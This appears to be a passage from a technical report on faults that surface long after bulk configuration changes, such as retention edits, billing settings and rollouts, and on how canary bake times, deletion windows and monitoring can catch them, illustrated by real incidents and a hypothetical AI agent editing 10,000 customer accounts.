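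Another danger is that a bulk change on a busy date will compete with regular jobs for the system's capacity. On Sunday 28 February 2021, the Japanese bank Mizuho switched accounts in bulk to a new type, the "e-account". Japan's regulator, the Financial Services Agency, found that the bank had not sufficiently considered the risk of migrating data at the end of the month, when the load is usually heavy (*Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc*, 2021).

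Mizuho described the failure in its own report on the causes and on preventing a recurrence, *株式会社みずほ銀行におけるシステム障害にかかる原因究明・再発防止について* (2021). At 9:50 a.m. a file used by the deposit system exceeded its capacity, and every update to fixed-term deposits began to fail. Up to 4,318 cash machines stopped working, and machines kept 5,244 cards and passbooks that customers had inserted. About 6,400 error messages appeared in the first 15 minutes, but technicians took more than seven hours to recognize that the part of the system serving the cash machines had shut down.

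Mizuho now avoids mass migrations on days such as month end unless the effect on customers is limited and it has prepared for trouble. Operators of AI agents could follow the same rule and still learn from the month-end run. They could change the canary accounts a few days before month end, let the month-end jobs process them, and change the other accounts after the busy period.

### Silent failures in a system of AI agents

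Almost all of this evidence comes from conventional software. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant built on language models, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and analyses. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while automated checks showed everything as healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

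Wu gives ranges and individual cases, but no median:

| What failed | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The assistant's replies to its owner | 13 hours |
| A component that had lost a file it needed and fell back to unfiltered output | 5 days |
| A monitoring script | 7 days |
| Backups to an external disk | 60 days |

The range is approximate, since Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. Tests or the next run usually exposed errors in the code quickly. The failures that lasted for weeks were usually outside the code, for example in operating system permissions or a forgotten installation step. One daily job had passed its tests and been installed, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

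People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code, caught almost none of the 22. This is partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. The 70% may also be high because the owner was unusually attentive.

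Language models can make wrong output harder to recognize. In one nightly job, error messages got mixed into the material a model was supposed to summarize. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a normal digest. A conventional job might have printed the error messages, which a reader would have recognized at once.

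The 13-hour failure comes closest to an AI agent changing a setting. The agent saved notes under a file name the system reserved for a special purpose. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a code word, which the system removed before sending the reply. The harm began immediately, so a short waiting period would have been enough to catch it if somebody had sent a message.

Wu's study covers a single system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant and without independent reviewers. It also leaves out failures that were still undiscovered when it ended, so the longest delays may be missing. The study did not set out to examine bulk changes, but it includes one small example, in which an automated tool added the same faulty lines to eight job scripts. In each script, a safeguard caught the resulting error and let the job continue without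 its new validation step, and all the tests still passed.

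## Retention and deletion policies

A retention policy sets how long a system keeps data before deleting it. Like a billing plan, it has no effect until a scheduled job reads it. A mistaken deletion is harder to correct than a wrong invoice, which can be refunded, because a company cannot recreate customer records once the last copy is gone.

An edit to a retention policy at first changes only a stored number, for example from 365 days to 30. Every record still exists until the deletion job runs, and an operator can undo a mistake by restoring the old number. After the job runs, whether the company can recover the records depends on several further delays.

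### From the edit to the last copy

Deletion usually goes through five stages:

1. The new policy reaches the systems that enforce it.
2. A job known as a sweeper finds the items that are now too old and marks them for deletion.
3. The items go into soft deletion, where users can't see them but an administrator can often still retrieve them.
4. The service purges the items from its live systems.
5. The backups that still contain them expire.

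According to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage frequently asked questions*, an edited policy can take up to 24 hours to go into effect, and customers cannot find out in advance when the job that applies it will run. A correction can take just as long, so an operator who spots a mistake on Sunday afternoon may be too late to stop deletions that night.

In Teams, Microsoft's program for chats and meetings, the sweeper typically takes one to seven days to run. It moves expired messages to a hidden folder, where they stay for at least a day, and a later run deletes them for good. Microsoft calculates that a message with a one-day limit could last 16 days (1 + 7 + 1 + 7). On the quickest schedule, it would be gone in about four days. A one-week wait could therefore cover the whole process in one mailbox and none of it in another.

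Soft-delete periods differ widely. The table's sources are Google's *How retention works*, Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, Microsoft's *Lifecycle management policies that delete blobs*, and the Teams manual.

| Service | How long deleted data stays retrievable |
|---|---|
| Gmail | About 30 days, for administrators |
| Google Drive | Possibly up to 25 days, for administrators |
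| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default since March 2024, but customers can change this |
| Azure Blob Storage | As long as the customer's soft-delete setting allows, if it is on |
| Microsoft Teams | At least 1 day, then until the next sweep, and only through legal search tools |

Google Cloud says that it generally takes about two months to delete data from its live systems, and that backups containing the data expire within about 180 days of the deletion request. Customers cannot rely on recovering data throughout those 180 days, because Google keeps the backups for disasters such as the loss of a data centre and can make the data unreadable sooner by destroying the encryption key. Extra live copies do not help with recovery either, because the system deletes the record from all of them.

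A retention edit can also do irreversible harm almost immediately. Vault, Google's tool for managing retention, can keep emails for investigators after users have deleted them. If a new rule ends that protection, Gmail immediately purges any message that its user deleted more than 30 days earlier. Google recommends trying new rules on a small group of users first, but those users are unlikely to miss emails they deleted months ago. Somebody would have to search Vault before and after the change to notice the loss.

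### Too short and too long

When a retention period is too short, the first deletion does most of the damage. The University of Toronto's *What will happen when the policy is implemented on September 30, 2024?* explains how a coming 30-day limit on Teams chats would affect staff. The first scheduled deletion would remove every message already older than 30 days, and newer messages would be deleted as they reached the limit.

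A retention period that is too long destroys no data, and users rarely complain that a record still exists. The error may surface months or years later, when an auditor asks why the company has the data or a court orders the company to produce it. Correcting the setting normally deletes the excess data at the next sweep. But a company that expects a lawsuit has to put relevant data under a legal hold, which overrides the deletion rules, so data it should have deleted years ago can become evidence.

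Data can also persist despite a correct policy if another system has a copy. IAPP's *Data retention in a distributed system* gives the example of a changed phone number in an address book. The old number has to be removed from every other system, just as if the user had deleted it.

The Police National Computer, Britain's main store of criminal records, kept some records too long and then deleted others it should have kept. The Home Office's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021) describes a project to delete records that the police could no longer lawfully keep, from cases that ended in no further action. The law changed in 2003, the work was formally requested in 2007, and the team started in 2019. It applied the new code in February 2020 but did not run it until November, and the deletions came on 9 January 2021. One coding error caused the system to wrongly delete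 112,697 people's records. A linked database lost 26,329 DNA records the same day.

The team understood what had happened within two days, whereas the unlawful records had stayed in place for years. All the lost data was recoverable, but restoring it took 15 weeks. The Home Office's Matthew Rycroft told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the incident had also left some data in place that should have been deleted. News of the loss also drew attention to the older problem. Computer Weekly's *Loss of 150,000 police records made worse by management failures* quotes a campaigner who asked why the police were keeping so much data they didn't need.

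J.P. Morgan Securities, a US brokerage, also lost records while clearing out old ones, according to US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) findings quoted by Singer (2023) in *Securities Industry Commentator*. The firm began deleting obsolete documents in 2016, but the deletion tasks kept failing. In June 2019, employees investigating the failures ran the tasks on emails from early 2018, which the firm had to keep for three years. They thought this was safe because the archive vendor had confirmed in writing that its settings blocked the permanent deletion of recent messages. But the vendor had not applied those settings to one email domain, and the tasks permanently deleted about 47 million messages from 8,700 mailboxes.

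The missing setting did no harm until somebody tried to delete something, which makes it a trigger-dependent fault. Deleting one expendable recent message in each email domain would have exposed it. The firm discovered the loss in October 2019, according to JD Supra, about four months after the deletions and long after any of the fixed periods in the table would have ended. The loss affected at least 12 investigations, eight of them by SEC staff. In 2023 the firm agreed to pay a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

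### One edit that covered 145,000 people

In 2020 the accounting firm KPMG tried to remove one person from a retention policy for Teams chats, but the change applied the policy to the whole firm, and 145,000 users lost their personal chats. Office 365 for IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020) infers from a press report that an administrator picked the wrong option on the settings page. Channel conversations and shared files survived because other settings govern them.

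A backup could have preserved the text for legal searches, but Microsoft provided no way to load it back into Teams as chats. Microsoft still warns users that messages deleted by a retention policy can't be recovered. A company should check how long a backup lasts and whether it can restore the data to where people use it.

KPMG had little reason to run a canary, because the intended change affected only one person. Azure's storage rules allow a similar mistake. A rule meant for the folder "container1" also covers "container11" and "container1234" if its author leaves out the final slash, and a rule with no folder name covers the whole storage account. An AI agent could make either mistake in a single edit, so capping the number of edits would not help. The operator would have to check how many people or files the policy covers before and after the edit.

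### UniSuper and the blank field

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran many of its systems in Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss of one of the fund's environments there to its setup in early 2023. Google's staff created the environment with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool then applied a default that nobody involved knew about, which set the environment to be deleted automatically after one year.

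In May 2024 Google's system deleted UniSuper's cloud without warning, because Google sent deletion notices only when a customer had asked for the deletion. The fund's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

UniSuper also had backups in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service that the deletion did not affect. Google says these backups and another company's backup software made a rapid recovery possible. Even so, UniSuper and Google staff worked around the clock for several days to restore the network, applications and data. Backups stored only inside the deleted environment would presumably have been lost too.

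This was an elapsed-time fault with a delay of a year, so no realistic bake would have caught it. Google had replaced the tool with an automated process in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the environment still had the expiry date the old tool had set. After the outage, Google searched its database and reviewed every similar environment by hand. A search for unexpected expiry dates would have found the error in 2023.

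The mistake came from people using a conventional tool. An AI agent that creates thousands of items through such a tool could leave the same optional field blank every time, and every item would get the same unwanted term.

### Measures that show missing data

A system asked for a deleted record often returns an empty list instead of an error, perhaps faster than before because it has less to search. Error rates and response times can therefore stay normal, or even improve, after a large loss. The Police National Computer was available 99.95% of the time over the three years before the Home Office review, a period that includes the deletions. Its staff learned of the loss through the teams that run the DNA and fingerprint databases, and according to the review, it is unclear when they would otherwise have noticed.

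*Data Integrity*, another chapter of Google's guidance on running large services, treats uptime and sound data as separate requirements. It cites a study of 19 data recoveries at the company, the hardest of which involved deletions or low-level corruption discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live.

Total storage can also be misleading, because Azure's soft-deleted files still take up space. The total may not fall until the service purges them, and by then they can no longer be recovered.

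Counting what the deletion job does is more useful. Microsoft's *Monitor lifecycle management policy runs* shows the report that Azure can send after each run. In its example, five files were due for deletion, the job deleted three, and two failed. An alert on failures would point to the two files that survived. To catch a retention period that is too short, the operator has to check whether the number due is higher than it should be. The report comes after the run, so it helps to save the data only if soft deletion is on. Counting the items older than the new limit before promoting the change gives a similar figure while all the data still exists.

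Comparing each day's deletions with the usual volume can catch retention periods that are too short, which raise the number, and ones that are too long, which lower it. The Home Office review recommends looking into automatic limits that suspend a job when it deletes too much. It also recommends that staff reassess every four weeks any job scheduled for a future date. That would have meant about two more checks between the November run and the January deletions.

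A company can also check that 100% of the items under legal hold still exist after a sweep. Anything less is serious, but the check doesn't cover other data. At J.P. Morgan Securities, the messages under legal hold survived, so this check would have passed even though 47 million other messages disappeared.

### The retention edit in the 10,000 accounts

In the example, the agent cut retention from 365 days to 30, and the next weekly deletion job ran on Sunday the 8th. Suppose each account collects data at a steady rate. The previous week's job removed everything older than 365 days, so by that Sunday an account holds 372 days of data. The job then removes 342 days' worth instead of the 7 it would have removed with the correct setting. That is 49 times as much, and 92% of the account's data.

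A week later, the job again removes only 7 days' worth of records, those that have passed the 30-day limit since the last run. The deletion volume is abnormal for only one night, so an operator who first checks it after the second run sees nothing wrong.

The operators promoted the change on Wednesday, so the total volume on Sunday is also 49 times normal. A limit of twice the usual volume would stop the job after about 4% of the deletions. If they had kept the change to the 100 canary accounts until Monday, the total would have risen by only 48%, and the same limit would not have stopped the job. To detect the problem, they would have needed to compare deletions per account in the canary and control groups, where the ratio is 49 to 1.

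If the agent had instead typed an extra zero and set retention to 3,650 days, the job would have removed nothing from these accounts for the next nine years, and the same comparison would have revealed the mistake on the first Sunday.

How much the company can save depends on when somebody looks. With a seven-day soft-delete period, the default in Google Cloud Storage, the dates are:

| Date | Event | Can the company still recover the data? |
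|---|---|---|
| Tuesday the 3rd | The agent edits the canary accounts | Nothing is missing yet |
| Wednesday the 4th | The agent edits the other 9,900 | Nothing is missing yet |
| Sunday the 8th | The job deletes 335 days of data too many per account | Yes, from soft deletion |
| Tuesday the 10th | The canary accounts' tokens expire | Yes, for five more days |
| Sunday the 15th | The soft-delete period ends | Only from separate backups |
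| 1st of next month | The wrong invoices go out | Only from separate backups |

If the token failures prompt the operators to check all three settings against the contract, they will have five days left to restore the records. If they correct only the token lifetime, they could miss the deletion until after the recovery window closes on Sunday. A 30-day window would last until the 8th of the next month, so the complaints about invoices might also reveal the loss in time. But people could take much longer than 30 days to notice a loss, and the recovery window has to outlast that delay.

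The operators also have to correct the policy before they restore the records, or the next job can delete them again. Microsoft warns of a similar problem in Azure, where a rule still in force can re-archive files that a customer has brought back from the archive. On a system like Azure's, a correction can take a day to take effect, so the operators should wait until then to restore anything.

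## Errors that wait for another change or build up slowly

Certificates expire, invoices go out and deletion jobs run on known dates, so an operator can look up when an error in one of them will appear. An error that appears only after some other event has no such date, because that event could happen tomorrow, in six years or never.

Other faults build up until something runs out, such as memory or disk space. This doesn't happen on a scheduled date either, but an operator can often estimate the date within a day or two after the change is made.

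### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's report on this outage in full. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules, called policies, from a database there.

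1. On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks and rolled it out region by region. The faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so every region looked healthy.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database, which copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Service Control read the policy, ran the faulty code and crashed, because the code could not handle a missing value. This happened in every region, and each time the program restarted, it crashed again.

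Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the new code everywhere, using a "red button" that its developers had included as a precaution. But one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. The copies didn't wait for random intervals before retrying, a second hidden fault that had done no harm until they all had to restart at once.

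*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares the new code to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. Each time a region showed no problems, the rollout moved on to the next, so the faulty code reached every region. A slower rollout would have helped only by luck. If the code had still been in just one region on 12 June, only that region would have crashed.

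In its report, Google blames the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually, starting with internal projects. Google says that with a flag, they would have caught the fault in staging, before it reached customers. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault took two weeks to appear in production. The doubt seems justified, because the new code would run only if the flag allowed it and a policy triggered it. Engineers who turned on the flag without adding such a policy would have seen nothing wrong.

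The policy was also a change, and it did harm almost at once. If Google had sent it to one region first, even a short wait before sending it to the others would have caught the problem. Google now plans to spread this kind of data gradually, although Hochstein wonders whether differences between regions will themselves cause an outage.

ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that Google attributed the outage to an invalid automated update. An AI agent filling in thousands of records could trigger a similar failure by leaving blank a field that older code ignored but newer code needs. The agent's operators would have a good chance of catching the problem if the edits reached a canary first.

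### Cloudflare's outage of 14 July 2025

An error at Cloudflare took longer to have an effect. Cloudflare (2025) traces the July outage of 1.1.1.1, its public DNS resolver, to an edit on 6 June. Engineers accidentally included the resolver's addresses in the settings of a new service that would run only in certain locations. Since the service was not yet in use, traffic did not change and no alert fired.

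On 14 July, engineers attached a test location to the new service. The location was offline, but attaching it made the network refresh its routes worldwide. Because of the June error, the refresh assigned the resolver's addresses to that one offline location, and data centres everywhere stopped announcing them to the internet. Most users of 1.1.1.1 lost the service for 62 minutes.

The onset delay was 38 days, and the detection delay was only nine minutes. Several engineers had reviewed the July change, which presumably looked harmless because it concerned an unused service and an offline location. The change went to every data centre at once because the older system that handled it could not deploy changes in stages.

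Cloudflare's remedy is to retire that system. A canary for the July change could have confined the outage to a few data centres, but one for the June change would have found nothing, because the error had no effect anywhere at the time. To catch it in June, somebody would have had to compare the addresses in the new service's settings with the ones that belonged there.

### Counting what has run

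In both cases the number of hours since the change told the engineers very little. They needed to know whether anything had yet used the part they had changed. Operators can keep a list of the events that would test a change and count how many canary accounts have been through each. For the hypothetical company with 10,000 accounts, the list might look like this after the 24-hour bake:

| Event that would test the change | Canary accounts where it has happened |
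|---|---|
| Customer's software connects with the new token | 100 |
| Software renews the token | 0 |
| Deletion job runs | 0 |
| Billing system drafts an invoice | 0 |
| Customer moves to another plan | 0 |
| Customer closes the account | 0 |

Five of the six rows are at zero, even though the dashboards showed no problems. Renewals, deletions and invoices will happen on schedule, but the last two events depend on what customers do. If one customer in 200 changes plan in a given month, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 canary customers will do so in the first month, and still about a 5% chance after six months. Moving a test account to another plan would be quicker than waiting.

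The entries on such a list have to be specific. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, when engineers used a "killswitch" to turn off a rule in its web firewall (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly, but a bug that was many years old made other code fail when it looked for the rule's results and found none. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. An entry for "killswitch" would have shown several successful uses without showing that none of them was on an execute rule.

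Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that the killswitch was meant to improve reliability. Emergency tools run rarely, so their bugs can survive for years. The change also reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare has since finished a large project to make such configuration changes safer.

Some faults cause a failure only when two unusual conditions occur together. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at a London data centre on 20 October 2026. The site had two power feeds, backup batteries and generators. The controller that started the generators measured voltage on the supply side of each feed's circuit breaker. One breaker was open for repairs when a cable fault cut the other feed. The controller still detected voltage on the supply side of the open breaker, so it did not start the generators, and the batteries ran out within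 minutes. The disruption lasted more than six hours. Staff had tested the generators six days earlier, but the test had evidently not covered this combination of conditions.

Even a code path that runs constantly can contain an unnoticed error. EE's billing system handled calls to 150 for almost six years before its error cost anyone money. The number of calls processed in that time would have been falsely reassuring, because finding the error required checking which country the system had assigned to the calls.

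### Leaks, disks and queues

A memory leak uses up memory a little at a time. In the same way, log files can fill a disk, usage can creep up to a quota, and a queue can grow until it hits its limit. If the growth is steady, a simple estimate works for all of these:

**time to failure = remaining headroom / growth rate**

A test of AI-written software gives a realistic rate for growth in memory use. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) used a tool built on a language model to write four web applications, all of which passed their functional tests. The researchers then ran each application under heavy load for 50 hours on a server with 16 GB of memory, and memory use rose in all four. In one, which stored credit card passwords, it rose by about 1.5 GB, or 0.03 GB an hour.

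If the server had 12 GB free at the start, it would run out of memory after 12 / 0.03 = 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. At the end of a 24-hour bake it would be working normally with more than 11 GB free, but memory use would already have risen by 0.7 GB. An operator who noticed the rise would have over two weeks to act. Response times would not have given the same warning, because this application's response times trended downwards over the 50 hours even though its memory use grew fastest of the four.

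Memory use also varies with traffic, so a rise over a few hours may mean nothing. The researchers used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares each reading with every later one and counts how many pairs rise and how many fall. If far more pairs rise than fall, the trend is unlikely to be chance. They then estimated the growth rate with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all the pairs, which a few spikes barely affect. They caution that a trend alone does not prove the software is deteriorating. A program may be filling a cache, in which case its memory use will level off.

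Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, using three programming languages and 48-hour runs. Memory use rose significantly in most cases. Comparable programs written by people showed similar trends, some of them stronger, so there is little reason to think AI-written code is worse in this respect. But an agent can deploy a lot of code quickly, and passing the functional tests is weak evidence of how that code will behave after a week.

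A change to one program can make memory use grow outside that program. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a leak in Azure that began with a bug fix. A program had been waiting indefinitely for its settings file to change, which blocked restarts, so developers made it check every five seconds instead. Each check left a small object in the operating system's memory, adding about 17,000 a day, while the program's own memory use stayed low.

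RESIN, Microsoft's system for finding memory leaks, combines readings for the same program from many machines because the effects of traffic tend to cancel out. Lou and colleagues report that unexpected virtual machine restarts caused by low memory fell by a factor of 41.

A canary can also make the time to failure look much too long when all the accounts share the resource that is running out. Suppose an agent's edit makes each account write an extra 20 MB of logs a day to a shared disk with 1,000 GB free. The 100 canary accounts add 2 GB a day, so the disk would last 500 days. After promotion, 10,000 accounts would add 200 GB a day, so it would last only five days. The operators should therefore multiply the canary's growth by 100 before they decide whether to promote the edit.

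A queue may show no trend during the canary. A system that can process 1,000 jobs an hour and normally receives 900 has no lasting backlog. If an edit gives each account it reaches 15% more jobs, the total rises to about 901 during the canary, and the queue still doesn't grow. After promotion the total is 1,035, and the backlog grows by 35 jobs every hour. The operators could have predicted this from the number of jobs per canary account, but not from the length of the queue.

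### Tracing a late fault to an earlier rollout

When a fault appears, somebody has to work out which of many earlier changes caused it. Li and colleagues report 2018 results for Gandalf, Microsoft's rollout monitor for Azure, which did this automatically. Gandalf used the previous 30 days to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, then looked for large deviations. Each fault then counted as a vote against every component updated earlier on the same machine. If the same fault had also been occurring before an update, that counted as evidence against blaming that update.

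Gandalf added up the votes over four periods after the update: the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and the whole time since. It weighted these periods 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fault in the first hour falls within all four, so it gets a total weight of 15, while a fault after three days gets a weight of 1. Gandalf also checked whether at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received the update, and it reduced the scores of older rollouts further.

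Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's host machines. It was right in 92.4% of the cases it flagged, and no bad rollout of this software caused a high-impact outage. It blocked 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached production. One of these was the network update that crashed machines 24 to 72 hours later. An upgrade script had missed one version of the hardware. Gandalf identified the right update even though many others were under way.

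Gandalf was more accurate when it gave less weight to older rollouts. Without this adjustment, its precision fell by 58.8% and it missed more real problems. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* explains that a new fault is less likely to come from an old rollout than from a recent one.

In Google's June outage, Gandalf's weights would give the policy change made minutes before the crashes a score 15 times as high as that of the faulty code from two weeks earlier, even before the reduction for age. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the component Gandalf identifies may be the trigger rather than the root cause. Undoing the trigger can end an outage, but it leaves the older error in place for a later change to set off.

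## How organisations set bake time

Several large technology companies have published the waiting times they use. Most range from a few minutes to a few days, which is too short to reveal many of the faults described so far. The companies based these times mainly on how long customers take to use a new version in all the usual ways and on how many other releases are waiting.

### Waiting for customers to use the change

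Liguori's 2020 article for AWS gives the most detailed numbers. Amazon first installs new software on "one box", a single server or similarly small unit that handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area. It then updates the rest of that area and moves on to other regions in waves. A typical team waits at least:

- one hour after each one-box stage
- 12 hours after the first regional wave
- two to four hours after each later wave

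The system also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to one function, so that customers are likely to have run all the new code. If the team's main alarm goes off during the bake, the system automatically restores the previous version.

Liguori describes these times as a compromise between speed and the risk of harming several regions. Amazon had 24 regions at the time, and updating them one by one could have taken weeks. The first wave goes to a quiet region, which limits any damage. The second goes to a busy one, where customers will probably use every part of the new code. After that the team has more confidence in the change, so it waits less and updates more regions at once. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days, though large or critical services take longer.

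Suppose the hypothetical company had rolled out its three settings at that pace, starting on Tuesday the 3rd. The last accounts would have changed around Monday the 9th, a day after the deletion job and a day before the first tokens expired. If the operators had compared deletions in changed and unchanged accounts, they could have spared the last accounts from the retention error, but they would still have missed the other two errors. A minimum of 100 requests would not have helped either, because more traffic does not make an invoice go out sooner.

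Amazon also limits when a deployment can start. Its teams avoid nights, weekends and holidays, when engineers take longer to respond. Many also avoid Fridays and late afternoons, because some faults take hours to appear. These limits help little when a fault takes longer to appear, as when it depends on Sunday's deletion job.

Microsoft advises customers to measure bake times in hours and days rather than minutes. It also recommends a longer bake for each successive group, to allow for different time zones and patterns of use. Amazon instead shortens the wait as the rollout proceeds, which makes sense if later groups use the software much as earlier ones did. Microsoft's assumption that each new group may use it differently seems safer for edits to customer accounts, because a feature that only a few large customers use may not come up in the first groups at all. Neither approach helps much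 with calendar faults, which appear only on certain dates.

Azure sets mandatory bake times through central policies, so developers cannot choose their own. Microsoft says it deliberately gives up speed so that problems have time to appear. Customers of Azure's API Management service, which handles traffic to companies' programming interfaces, can expect at least 24 hours between phases of an update, according to Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances*.

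### Slow for software, fast for settings

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications from more than 200 locations around the world. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how its speed depends on the type of change:

| Type of change | Usual speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own software | Two to three weeks for the whole rollout | To stop a software fault from spreading worldwide |
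| Security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Daily updates, with a bake of more than 12 hours | All customers share the data, so an error could affect everyone |
| Customers' own settings | 5 to 10 minutes for the whole rollout | Customers of such services expect it |

Most of the edits that this report's hypothetical agent makes would count as settings, the category that rolls out fastest. How fast settings roll out depends on what customers expect, not on how long a fault might take to appear. Customers have good reason to expect speed, since one who is trying to block an attack can't wait two weeks. But customer settings also led to both of Front Door's outages in October 2025. Microsoft then slowed their rollout to about 45 minutes, and planned to speed it up again once it had added more safeguards.

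A customer who changes one setting can check the result and correct it, but when an agent changes that setting on 10,000 accounts, one mistake can affect them all. The bulk change is closer to a software release, so operators have a good case for rolling it out as slowly as one, even if their tools handle each edit as a minor settings change.

Even two to three weeks does not catch everything. As Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, a trigger-dependent fault can get through the whole rollout.

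### The queue behind a canary

A long bake delays the releases that come after it. Google points out that a team releasing daily cannot run a week-long canary if it tests one release at a time, whereas a team releasing weekly can run fairly long ones. At 20 releases a day, each would get at most 72 minutes if the team worked around the clock, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour day.

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements, and engineers find it harder to track what is running where, especially in an emergency. Agents that produce changes faster will make this limit harder to follow.

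A canary also has to run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests, and it should include busy hours, because performance faults usually appear only under heavy load. The monitoring window has to match the canary's length. If a 30-minute canary uses an error count for the past hour, half of that hour came before the change, and an unrelated burst of errors in that half could make a good release look bad.

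Google admits that these requirements can conflict. It suggests basing a canary's length on the record of past canaries instead of hypothetical worst cases. This is sensible for faults that appear quickly, but the record of a canary that ended after an hour won't include faults that appeared a month later. A team that relies only on such records could keep its bake times too short and never find out.

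Meta faces the same pressure. In an August 2026 paper, KL and colleagues explain that some faults show only after hours of traffic, but a deployment cannot wait indefinitely because other deployments are queued behind it, the engineer who made the change is waiting, and the surrounding systems keep changing. Meta therefore has to decide within a time budget, on imperfect evidence. The paper gives no standard bake time because the period varies between deployments.

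A system called the Service Health Checker decides whether each code or configuration change can proceed. Each of its checks has three parts:

1. A measurement, such as the error rate on the servers that have the change.
2. A limit, which can be a fixed number or a comparison with unchanged servers.
3. The phases of the rollout in which the check applies. An engineer can leave a check out of the smallest canaries, for example, where there is too little data to judge.

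If a check fails, most deployment systems at Meta restore the previous version. Others pause and call an engineer.

False alarms make the queue longer because each one stops or reverses a sound deployment. If an engineer needs three hours to clear a false alarm, every release waiting behind it starts three hours late. Engineers who get too many false alarms also stop investigating them. KL and colleagues traced false alarms to causes including limits that were too tight, canaries that were too small, and other teams' unreliable services.

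To reduce false alarms, Meta began labelling past alarms as true or false and showing each check's owner how well the check had performed. Owners can now replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data before using it. These and other improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

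With fewer false alarms, Meta can run longer bakes without lengthening the queue. But the 2.7% does not measure how many real faults the checks miss, and the paper gives no figure for that. KL and colleagues warn that a team could eliminate almost all false alarms by setting very loose limits. The 30-day replay is also a poor test of checks for late faults, because it may not include a quarter-end run.

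### Defaults and limits in rollout tools

Companies that don't build their own rollout systems depend on the settings their tools offer. In Amazon ECS, which runs customers' software on Amazon's cloud, the canary bake time defaults to ten minutes and can be set from zero to 24 hours. The AWS manual describes 10 to 30 minutes as typical. KL and colleagues found that most service owners at Meta never changed the default health check. If people treat bake times the same way, the ten-minute default affects far more rollouts than the 24-hour maximum.

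The maximum is a technical limit, because ECS treats any deployment stage that reaches 24 hours as failed and starts to restore the old version. Customers who deploy through CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for setting up systems from templates, have 36 hours for the entire deployment.

Since May 2026, Amazon ECS users have been able to wait longer. AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces pause and continue controls for service deployments* (2026) announced that a deployment can pause for up to 14 days while a person or program decides whether to continue. Pausing just before the second shift of traffic would keep the canary running for that long. The whole deployment can last at most 30 days, one day less than the longest billing month.

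The operator also chooses whether ECS continues or rolls back if nobody responds before the pause ends. If it is set to continue, ECS promotes the change even if nobody has checked the canary. Rolling back is safer for a change that might have delayed effects, though it means starting the wait again.

Amazon has a separate tool, AppConfig, for distributing settings. AWS's *Using predefined deployment strategies* recommends sending new settings to another 20% of targets every six minutes, then watching for alarms during a final bake of 30 minutes. It describes this as a long deployment, although the first fifth of the targets gets the settings less than half an hour before the last fifth. AWS's automated compliance rule *appconfig-deployment-strategy-minimum-final-bake-time* flags any strategy whose final bake is shorter than a chosen minimum, 30 minutes by default. Every target already has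 the new settings when the final bake begins, so this wait can lead to a quicker reversal but cannot limit how many targets an error reaches.

Google Kubernetes Engine, which manages sets of servers called clusters, allows much longer waits. Customers can upgrade groups of clusters in a fixed order, with a "soak time" between groups. Google Cloud's *gcloud container hub clusterupgrade update* gives a default of seven days and a maximum of 30. In an example from Google Cloud, a community bank waits 14 days after upgrading its testing clusters and another seven after upgrading its staging clusters, the last step before production. The second wait is shorter because the bank's software has already run on the new version for two weeks.

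That gives the bank at least three weeks before the upgrade reaches production. But a testing cluster might never produce a real invoice, so unless the bank runs its billing job there, three weeks of testing may reveal less about billing than one night in production.

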